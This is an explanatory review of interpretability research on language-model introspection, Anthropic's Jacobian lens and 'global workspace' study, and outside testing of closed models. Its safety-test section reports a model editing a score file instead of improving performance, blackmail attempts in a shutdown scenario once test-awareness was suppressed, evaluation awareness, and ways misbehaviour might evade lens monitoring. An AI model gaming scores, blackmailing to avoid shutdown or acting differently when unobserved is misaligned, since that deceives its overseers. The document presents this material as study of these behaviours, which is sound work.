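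Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, obtained a negative and a positive result from the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how far an injection moved the model's preference from "no" towards "yes", using logits, the scores a model gives to possible tokens before turning them into probabilities. They did this for a question about the injection and for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the first layer, at the highest strength, the difference was

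3.19 (injection question) − 3.22 (control questions) = −0.03.

The model seemed to detect these injections with 97.3% accuracy, but its answers to the control questions shifted just as far towards "yes". The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all layers and strengths. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study of training small models to introspect, reports the same correlation for the same model with the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", but concludes that the model has no bias towards "yes". Such a high correlation is better evidence for this bias than against it.

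Hahami and colleagues then injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama to identify the sentence. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, and a general shift towards answering "yes" could not help it do so. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injections were in early layers.

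In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a similar task with ten marked tokens and the option of answering "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own output as a clue and no other model had to grade it. On average, Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. These rates are not typical, because the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Llama also chose a position in 37% of trials with no injection, a much higher false-positive rate than Claude's.

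### A null result on eight models

Ferrara (August 2026) reported in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that eight open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could not tell whether someone had altered their computation. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara changed its activations, for example by setting some to zero, and then asked the model whether anything had changed. He compared the answers with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing, and runs with random perturbations.

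He measured performance by the probability that an altered run receives a higher detection score than a sham run, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the result was 0.5007. The statistical analysis put any real advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. This limit comes from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The test of all eight models also found no overall effect, but it had only 508 usable pairs, so it provides much weaker evidence about each of the other six.

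Ferrara meant the random perturbations to disturb the output as much as the main intervention did, but achieved this only for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral, they disturbed it about 40% more, and for the other six models he matched only the size of the change. The main result does not depend on this control, since the models failed to distinguish altered runs from sham runs.

The models' activations contained the information that the models failed to report. Linear probes on the activations identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral. Some signal is expected at the layer Ferrara had just altered, but probes at later layers made no errors. He also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes, and it classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs correctly, so his procedure can detect the ability when a model has it. The original Qwen2.5-7B always answered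 that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs. The alterations therefore affected its stated confidence, though not its yes-or-no answer.

### Why the studies disagree

Scale could explain why Opus 4.1 succeeded where Ferrara's small models failed, but Zou and colleagues found above-chance performance in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The results from Claude's base models and OLMo's checkpoints are stronger evidence that training has an influence. Training does not fully explain Ferrara's null result either, because all of those models had been trained further after the base stage. Training to deny inner states may still have contributed to Qwen2.5-7B always answering "no".

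Differences between the tests explain more. Results for Llama 3.1 8B, which several of the studies used, varied greatly with the test:

| Study | Change to the activations | Question | Result for Llama 3.1 8B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | Concept added to a sentence | Was there an injection? | Nothing beyond a general shift towards "yes" | – |
| Hahami and colleagues | Concept added to one of ten sentences | Which sentence? | Up to 88% correct | 10% |
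| Zou and colleagues | Concept added at one of ten tokens | Which token, if any? | 44% correct on average | 10% |
| Ferrara | Activations altered without adding a known concept | Did anything change? | 0.48 over 56 pairs | 0.50 |

The same model can thus locate an injected concept without reliably detecting whether an injection took place. Detection also depends on what is injected. When Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same size as their concept vectors, accuracy fell below chance, and random vectors also worked poorly on Claude. Ferrara's interventions contained no known concept, so they may have been harder to detect for the same reason. He also required answers in a fixed data format, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, though not in the larger Qwen3-235B. None of these studies tested Ferrara's interventions and concept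 vectors with the same prompt, so this explanation is likely but untested.

The Claude result could also be partly an artefact. Lindsey's control questions ruled out a tendency to say "yes" to everything, but not a tendency to say "yes" to questions that resemble the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B had little bias towards "yes" on simple factual questions. But when they asked whether another model had received an injection, Qwen said "yes" at many layers as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the better layers, under strong injection, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer it said "yes" to the original question more often than to any of these, so some of the effect survived. Nobody has published the same controls for Claude.

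Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also object that "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's design. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Claude's pattern on the original test, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish gaslight trials from injection trials.

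Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly inside the model counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal state in the way Lindsey requires. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means, but it also matters to developers. If a model confuses a strange prompt with a change to its activations, its report that something is wrong does little to help them find the cause.

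### A test that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would combine these controls on Opus 4.1, at the layer and strength where it succeeded 20% of the time. Each concept would appear in an injected trial, a gaslight trial and an unaltered trial, and Claude would choose between "activations", "prompt" and "neither". Claude should distinguish injected trials from gaslight trials if it detects changes to its activations in particular, but confuse them if it detects only that something is odd. Questions about hands, or about injections into another model, would show how many of its "yes" answers come from the style of the question.

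Running the same prompt with Ferrara's interventions instead of concept vectors would test whether the type of intervention explains his null result. If Claude detected the concepts but not Ferrara's interventions, the two sets of findings would be compatible. Researchers could test the effects of scale and training by repeating the experiment on smaller Claude models and on checkpoints from successive stages of Opus 4.1's training.

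Singh and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat Lindsey's study directly. Today, API users can run only the gaslight and unaltered trials, but Anthropic could give an outside group de facto white-box access to run the injections. If Claude often reported an injected thought in gaslight trials, that would count against the stronger reading of Lindsey's result, but a correct denial would not show whether Claude can detect a real injection.

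## Reportable concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an invited review

In Lindsey's introspection tests, researchers added a concept to Claude's activations and asked Claude to name it. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of concepts already in the activations that Claude could put into words. The researchers looked for these concepts with a new tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which they used mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They concluded that Claude also reasons silently with the concepts they found this way. They compared these concepts to the contents of a "global workspace", a shared channel that, according to one theory in neuroscience, makes information in the brain available for speech and deliberate thought.

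Anthropic sent drafts to outside experts before publication. It published three of their responses with the paper, and one includes a replication on an open-weight model.

### From an averaged Jacobian to a list of words

Suppose researchers make a tiny change to one number in an activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the numbers in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of a number changed and a number affected. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts and, within each prompt, over every position t and every position t′ at or after it:

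J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t.

A concept may affect the output on a single prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging across many contexts removes most of these prompt-specific effects and keeps the effect the concept tends to have. J_ℓ therefore estimates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, which stands in for all the remaining layers. They then apply the model's own last steps, a rescaling and a matrix W_U that gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

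lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, and sorting them gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears neither in the prompt nor in Claude's answer, "8". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and works less well in earlier layers.

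Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so combinations of these vectors can produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define a narrower set, the J-space, as the activations that are sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. The nearest point in this set to an activation is its J-space component, and the rest of the activation is the remainder. The J-space component accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations.

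The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, and in the last few layers they simply show the next word. The researchers could not make sense of some lists from the layers in between.

### Swapping concepts inside Claude

A ranked list can show that a concept is present, but not that Claude uses it. Most of the causal tests therefore swap two concepts. The researchers measure how much of each J-lens vector an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything else alone. If the French and bridge directions from the first section were J-lens vectors, the activation 2 × (1, 2, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 7, 3) would become

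3 × (1, 2, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 8, 2).

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that each required one unspoken step. The answer changed to fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the vector for "8". If so, the swap would change the answer directly and would not be evidence about whether Claude reasons in steps. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if Claude works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards.

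Another test used directions that did not come from the lens. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged Claude's activations over prompts that implied it, then split the resulting direction into a J-space component and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space component gave the intended answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, gave it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the concept's J-space component fixed. This gap is the paper's best evidence that the J-space has a special role, because it would not appear if the lens had merely found one of many equally good directions.

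The same pattern appeared when Claude silently chose a sport and then named it. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made it name rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among Claude's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. With directions that did not come from the lens, swapping the J-space component did so in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder in 5%.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of Lindsey's test in which they began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. Without any injection, Claude's likeliest next word was "elephant", much as Qwen3-235B tended to guess "apple". The lens had already shown "elephant" while Claude was processing the question. When the researchers injected the J-lens vector for a different concept at that stage, Claude named that concept in most trials. Since the reply already claimed a detection, this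 result concerns how Claude names the thought and doesn't settle whether it notices an injection.

If many parts of the model read the same representation, one swap should change the answers to many questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a swap of "France" for "China" that changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Across all 192 trials, which also covered months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They failed mostly for concepts that the lens had shown only weakly beforehand, and swaps of numbers had the lowest success rate. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

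Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. When Claude was given a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made it call the language French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across many layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but Claude classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

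Two smaller results matter for the replication described below. In a couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so Sonnet 4.5, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose earlier words to suit a planned rhyme. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the lens's list, each in a later layer.

### Reading the lens in safety tests

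Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's safety tests. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another, a tester gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it took the results for a prompt injection, a text planted to manipulate a model.

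Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote one of the invited responses, found this second case very impressive because he would not have thought of that explanation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses about odd behaviour, but also to give many false positives and miss important things. Readers can't tell from the published cases how often either happens, because the researchers picked them.

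In a broader test, the researchers scored Opus 4.6's activations by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. The score agreed fairly well with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. Twelve of sixteen evaluations had a higher average score than real coding sessions inside Anthropic, and ten had a higher average than real chats. The other six did not, so the score could support a suspicion of evaluation awareness but not establish it.

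In a safety test for blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before Claude had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors of 28 tokens related to tests and fiction, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

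| | Normal Sonnet 4.5 | With the 28 vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

Gurnee and colleagues infer that recognising the test was one cause of Claude's good behaviour, though not the only one, since Claude still refused in most runs. Nanda objects that the intervention may only stop Claude from saying certain words. Claude reasons in writing before it acts, and each sentence influences the next. If it can't write "this is a test", its later reasoning may change even if it still recognises the test internally.

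In their general removal experiments, Gurnee and colleagues guarded against this problem by not removing any word that Claude was already likely to output. They describe no such exception in the blackmail test. Anthropic could test the objection by leaving the activations unchanged and banning the 28 tokens from Claude's output. If blackmail rose just as much, the original result would be weak evidence about what Claude recognises internally.

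Nanda still expects some real effect, because the normal model never attempted blackmail, even in the 29% of runs (about 52) where it did not mention a test. At the 7% rate seen after the removal, about four of those runs would have ended in blackmail. The comparison is rough, because runs in which Claude happens not to mention a test may differ in other ways from runs in which researchers prevent it from mentioning one.

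In two models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave, the lens also showed words such as "secretly" or "bias" on ordinary prompts, while it showed none or almost none in normal versions. Nanda cautions that such training may keep a model's narrow topic constantly active, which would make these models easier to catch than a real case. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough. Well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it, as fluent Spanish did.

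### What the commentators changed

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory behind the study, corresponded with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June 2026. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which collects the three responses, they write that the paper was still changing at the time, partly because of their questions. They italicized the findings that arrived after their first draft, so readers can see some of what the exchange added.

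One addition concerns "ignition", the theory's prediction that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache had objected that the draft did not demonstrate this. Anthropic then gave Claude sentences in which one word was a numerical blend of two country names. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. This measurement did not use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the lens's output becomes readable.

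The J-space held about 25 active vectors at a time, far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. But when Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Many of the 25 vectors seem to represent different words for the same idea.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests from consciousness research, and Anthropic adapted two of them. In one, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then was asked to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in the earlier workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but Claude wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different one. The other test was Lindsey's equivalent of trace conditioning,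 in which a person or animal must link two events separated by a delay. Claude saw sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

These results are stronger evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because the theory's authors described in advance what they expected. But Anthropic designed and ran the experiments and decided which to report.

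The second response came from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems. They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that Claude has a set of representations it can report and reason with. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream works like the workspace in the theory, which connects separate specialised modules. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second. The lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so these directions might be expected to influence much else in the model, even if they do so through unrelated mechanisms. They remain very uncertain whether Claude has any subjective experience.

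### Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda accepts the paper's claims that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives better access to it than the logit lens. He is partly persuaded that the J-lens is useful in practice, and offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

Before the paper came out, Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used the advance draft to try the method on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged Jacobians over 25 prompts instead of 1,000, which should matter little, since Anthropic found that even ten worked almost as well. Nanda reports that a coding agent implemented the method fairly well from the paper, but he recommends checking its work. The team had to write new test questions that Qwen could answer, and did not refine them much.

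| Experiment | Claude | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | New item among the five likeliest outputs in 88% of trials | Weak but positive effect |
| Comparing J-lens vectors between layers | Three blocks of similar layers | Similar but less distinct; four or five overlapping bands |
| Thinking of something while copying a text | The concept often topped the list | Moderate success |
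| Concepts shared between languages | Reading and swapping both worked | Both recurred |
| Misspelled words | J-lens beat older lenses | Recurred |
| Associations | J-lens beat older lenses | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Two-step facts | Swap succeeded in 70% of trials | Weak effect; swapping the answer worked better |
| Poetry | Swapping the planned rhyme changed the line | Failed |
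| Arithmetic | Intermediate results appeared in order | Failed |

Nanda counts the association test as a success despite its low scores, because each of his questions had only one accepted answer, though several words would have been reasonable.

The two-step result is ambiguous for the reason that Anthropic's extra checks addressed. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the expected steps are France and then Paris. But a model might represent Paris roughly as

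Paris ≈ France + capital city.

Swapping "France" for another country would then change the answer directly, even if the model never used France as a separate step. If it did use France as a step, swapping "France" should work better than swapping "Paris" in some layers, as it did in Claude. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda thinks the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and too closely related to distinguish the two explanations. The result therefore neither confirms Anthropic's central test nor counts much against it.

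He suggests that the poetry and arithmetic tests failed because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable than Claude. The poetry test may also have failed because Anthropic's method looks for the planned rhyme at the line break, while Qwen 3.6 might store it at the end of the word before it. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced steering effect at the line break in two Gemma models but not in Qwen3 32B.

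Nanda writes that he replicated the core claims. His results support this for reading unspoken concepts, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a model reasons through these concepts step by step. The best causal result is on languages, but in discussing Claude's version, Nanda worries that an English word and its translation may have overlapping directions. He singles out the rhyme and multi-step arithmetic tests when explaining why Anthropic's evidence convinced him, and both tests failed on Qwen. His confidence in silent reasoning therefore comes largely from data on Claude that he could not check.

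The team also reported a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed phrases that mean "what does this mean?". When the researchers steered Qwen away from these tokens, it recognised puns and other wordplay less often. In one example, it answered a joke about a boiled egg being "hard to beat" with a list of the health benefits of eggs. Nanda calls the finding preliminary because steering can also damage a model.

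### Later work on open-weight models

Anthropic released code for the J-lens and the prompts from its experiments. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version where anyone can ask Qwen the spider question. Researchers and hobbyists have since computed lenses for many models, but most of this work is informal and is weaker evidence than a true reproduction would be.

*JLence* is an informal reimplementation that runs on one Mac and covers four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its numerical checks show that the code computes the lens correctly, but not that the models behave like Claude. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, reports success on all six of its readings from a model with 0.8 billion parameters and says that it includes no swap experiments. Other people have shared ready-made lenses without a full study. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*,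 from Blank's account, covers eight models, and *jspace lenses* covers five.

Model size is no longer an obstacle to computing a lens. Nanda's team computed one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, and *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides one for Inkling, an open-weight model with about 950 billion parameters. Inkling or the larger Qwen would be better than Qwen 3.6 27B for repeating the two-step and arithmetic tests, because a more capable model can answer harder questions without writing out its steps.

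A more formal paper from August 2026, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examines what the average in J_ℓ contains. The largest Jacobians come from a small share of the position pairs. In some of these pairs, the two positions are identical or close together, and the Jacobians reflect what the model is about to say. Others involve a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. The paper treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes building the lens from the largest Jacobians alone, or separating the two kinds with a mask. If this account is right, readers can't tell from an ordinary J-lens list whether a word is an imminent output or a more lasting concept.

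### What reviewers can learn from a draft

The commentators could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its reported results and propose rival explanations and new tests. Their three responses improve the paper, and readers can compare them with Anthropic's account. Anthropic chose the reviewers, but Nanda works for a competitor, and his published objection weakens one of the study's most quotable safety findings.

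None of them could verify the results on Claude. A reader of the draft had no way to know whether the lens gave meaningless lists on many other transcripts, or whether Anthropic had left out question sets on which swaps failed. Nanda's replication could not settle this either, since it used a different model.

Anthropic could have offered a stronger check without sharing any weights. The J-lens outputs a short list of words, so a reviewer could send new prompts, write down a prediction for each, and ask Anthropic to return every list and the result of every swap the reviewer specified. The reviewer would choose the cases and see the failures, but would still have to trust Anthropic to run the right model and report the results accurately. The exchange with Dehaene and Naccache was a partial version of this check, since they proposed tests and Anthropic ran them.

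Nanda would like to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models, whose activations he can study. Gemini is closer to Claude in ability than Qwen 3.6 27B is, so repeating the two-step, poetry and arithmetic tests on it could show whether they failed on Qwen because of its scale. But Gemini is also a closed model, so everyone outside Google would have to trust the result.

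## What outsiders can test through an API and on surrogate models

A claim about what happens inside a closed model often implies something about its answers, which anyone with API access can check. This check provides little evidence for the claim if rival explanations predict the same answers. Outsiders can also study a surrogate model, an open-weight model used in place of the closed one, but the results are of little use if the surrogate responds differently from the closed model.

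### From a mechanism to a prediction

In Anthropic's graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path estimated the size of a sum and another supplied its last digit. To test this through an API, an outsider has to turn it into a rule that predicts specific answers. One simple rule is that Claude outputs the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. For 36 + 59, the last digit is 5, so an estimate of 92 leads to 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. With an estimate of 89, the rule predicts the wrong answer, 85, because it is closer than 95.

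Under this rule, Claude's wrong answers should be off by exactly ten, or occasionally twenty, and it should almost never answer 94 or 96. An outsider could give the model thousands of new two-digit sums, tell it to write only the answer, and check the last digits of the wrong answers. If nearly all of those digits were right, this would be good evidence that the model doesn't merely estimate the whole sum, because estimating would often produce answers that are off by one or two.

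The same result would do much less to rule out the carrying method that Claude described when asked, because a model that sometimes forgot the carry would also answer 85. The two accounts differ on sums that need no carry, such as 32 + 51, where an estimate can still be wrong but there is no carry to forget. If the mistakes occurred mainly in sums with a carry, that would suggest the graph had left out a carrying step. Claude's answers alone could therefore have given some evidence on this question, provided the sums were suitable and there were enough mistakes.

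Even then, a failed prediction might refute only the rule the outsider added. Suppose Claude takes the tens digit directly from its estimate. An estimate of 79 for 32 + 48 would then produce 70 instead of 80, and mistakes would cluster among sums that end in 0 or 9. This rule also uses two paths but predicts a different pattern of errors.

### How much a successful prediction is worth

The weight of a success depends on how likely it was under each explanation. Suppose that a prediction comes true with probability 0.9 if the developer's claim is right and 0.7 if a rival is right. One success favours the claim by

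0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3 to 1,

and five independent successes favour it by

(0.9 / 0.7)⁵ ≈ 3.5 to 1.

Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely would now give the claim a probability of about 78%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take twelve successes. A failure has more weight than a success. Its probability is 0.1 under the claim and 0.3 under the rival, so one failure favours the rival by 3 to 1 and nearly cancels the five successes.

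Outsiders need far fewer tests if they choose predictions to which the claim and the rival explanation give very different probabilities. If a predicted result had a probability of 0.9 under the claim and 0.1 under the rival, observing it once would favour the claim by 9 to 1.

The calculation for five successes also assumes that they are independent. Five sums that each add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 may depend on the same part of the mechanism and succeed or fail together. Five such successes would then provide little more evidence than one. The ratio also compares only two explanations, so a third that nobody has considered might predict the results just as well.

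### Addition errors in Claude and GPT

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) contains the right kind of data for testing Anthropic's claim, though the study was not designed to do so. The Google team asked several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5, to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits, using 100 pairs of each length. Most of Opus 4.1's mistakes were "close carry" errors, in which the model wrote a digit that was one too high when the column to its right added up to 9, or one too low when that column added up to 10. Another common mistake was to shift one of the numbers sideways before adding. These two types of error explain 87.9% of the wrong answers from Opus 4.1, 77.5% of those from GPT-4o and 62.9% of those from GPT-5.

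A noisy estimate would produce carry errors when digits sum to 9 or 10, because the threshold for a carry is 10. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes errors in sums of three or more ten-digit numbers to noise in the model's activations, which pushes a value across a threshold. This mechanism resembles the approximate path in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

But *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes a different mechanism that predicts many of the same errors. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to predict carries from columns it has not reached. According to this account, it looks only one column ahead. If the digits in that column add up to 9, whether the column produces a carry depends on the next column to the right, which the model ignores.

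These explanations make different predictions for some columns that add up to 10, either from digits such as 4 and 6 or from 4 and 5 with an incoming carry. A model that looks one column ahead should handle 4 and 6 correctly but often fail on 4 and 5 with a carry, while a noisy estimate should fail about equally often on both. Bie and colleagues count the two cases together, so their published totals cannot show which explanation is right. Anyone with API access to a current model could collect new errors and sort them by case.

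Outsiders can also test models on sums of more than two numbers. Adding two digits produces a carry of at most 1, but in a sum such as 147 + 245 + 312 + 104 the carry is harder to guess from one column. *The Lookahead Limitation* reports that three models struggled specifically when looking one column ahead was not enough. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) summarises another account, by Levy and Geva, who found separate groups of neurons for each decimal position. That arrangement would explain why models often get a single digit wrong, even if they make no rough estimate of the whole sum.

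The Google results are therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim but add little support for it. They also concern a different Claude model and much longer answers, which a model writes over many steps. Outsiders also can't assume that an account of addition extends to other arithmetic. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that multiplication errors in several small base models did not follow the addition pattern. When small Qwen models got a digit wrong in the lower columns, the wrong digit usually still matched the correct one in being odd or even.

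Behavioural work on introspection also doesn't directly test Lindsey's claim that Claude can sometimes detect injected concepts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests whether frontier models know how they themselves would respond, and concludes that they have privileged access to this information. But a model could have this knowledge without being able to notice a change in its activations.

### What a closed model allows a researcher to infer

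Michaelov and colleagues judge whether a closed model is suitable by what the researcher wants to establish.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if its version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the software around it | Yes |
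| Infer a mechanism from behaviour | Only if the interface also returns the necessary information | Yes |
| Study a mechanism from the inside | No | Sometimes |

An API test of the two-path claim tries to infer a mechanism from behaviour, so it has to meet all three conditions in the table. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users specify an exact version, commits to keeping old versions available and gives assurances about both. The software around the model can also affect its answers. In Bie and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could run code, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. If a product did this without the user knowing, its answers would not be evidence of how the model adds.

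Another problem is that text output doesn't include the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. With an open-weight model, a researcher can learn from even a correct answer to 36 + 59 by checking whether the model gave more probability to 85 and 105 than to 94 and 96. A researcher who sees only text has to wait for mistakes. Asking a closed model how likely it thought each answer was would not help much. Michaelov and colleagues point out that such statements have no guaranteed relationship to the model's actual probabilities. They describe a similar problem in tests of grammar. Without probabilities, a researcher cannot compare how likely a model finds a correct sentence and an incorrect one, and must instead ask it which is correct, which also tests its ability to answer questions about language.

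Outsiders can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. An answer with a probability of 50% will usually appear between 40 and 60 times in 100 attempts, but one with a probability of 0.1% will probably not appear at all. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its API no longer lets users set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens.

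Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and otherwise to report the approximate version and the date. They make an exception for studies of deployed systems and their possible harms, where the closed product is the proper object of study.

### Same answers, different reasons

A surrogate solves the access problem but may not work like the model it replaces. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured a part of this difference that is visible from outside by testing whether models that give similar answers also rely on the same parts of the prompt. The Meta team used eleven models from four families: four Llama, four Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because users can't get token probabilities from either family.

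Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages, each with a true-or-false question. For every prompt they calculated the log-odds of the two answers,

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false).

They then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change,

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence).

If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.2, then ℓ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. If removing a sentence makes the answers equally likely, ℓ falls to 0, so Δℓ is 1.39 and the sentence was a strong reason to answer "true". A reason here is a part of the input that affects the answer, not a mechanism inside the model.

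The researchers compared each pair of models by r², the squared correlation, which is 1 if a straight line predicts one model's values perfectly from the other's and 0 if it doesn't help. Across the 55 pairs, the median r² was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for reasons. To check whether removing whole sentences was too crude a test, they also removed single words, using a random sample of 10,000. Agreement on reasons fell to 0.168, while agreement on answers barely changed.

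| Test on BoolQ (median r²) | Agreement on answers | Agreement on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, removing sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All questions, removing words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer "true", removing sentences | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false", removing sentences | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

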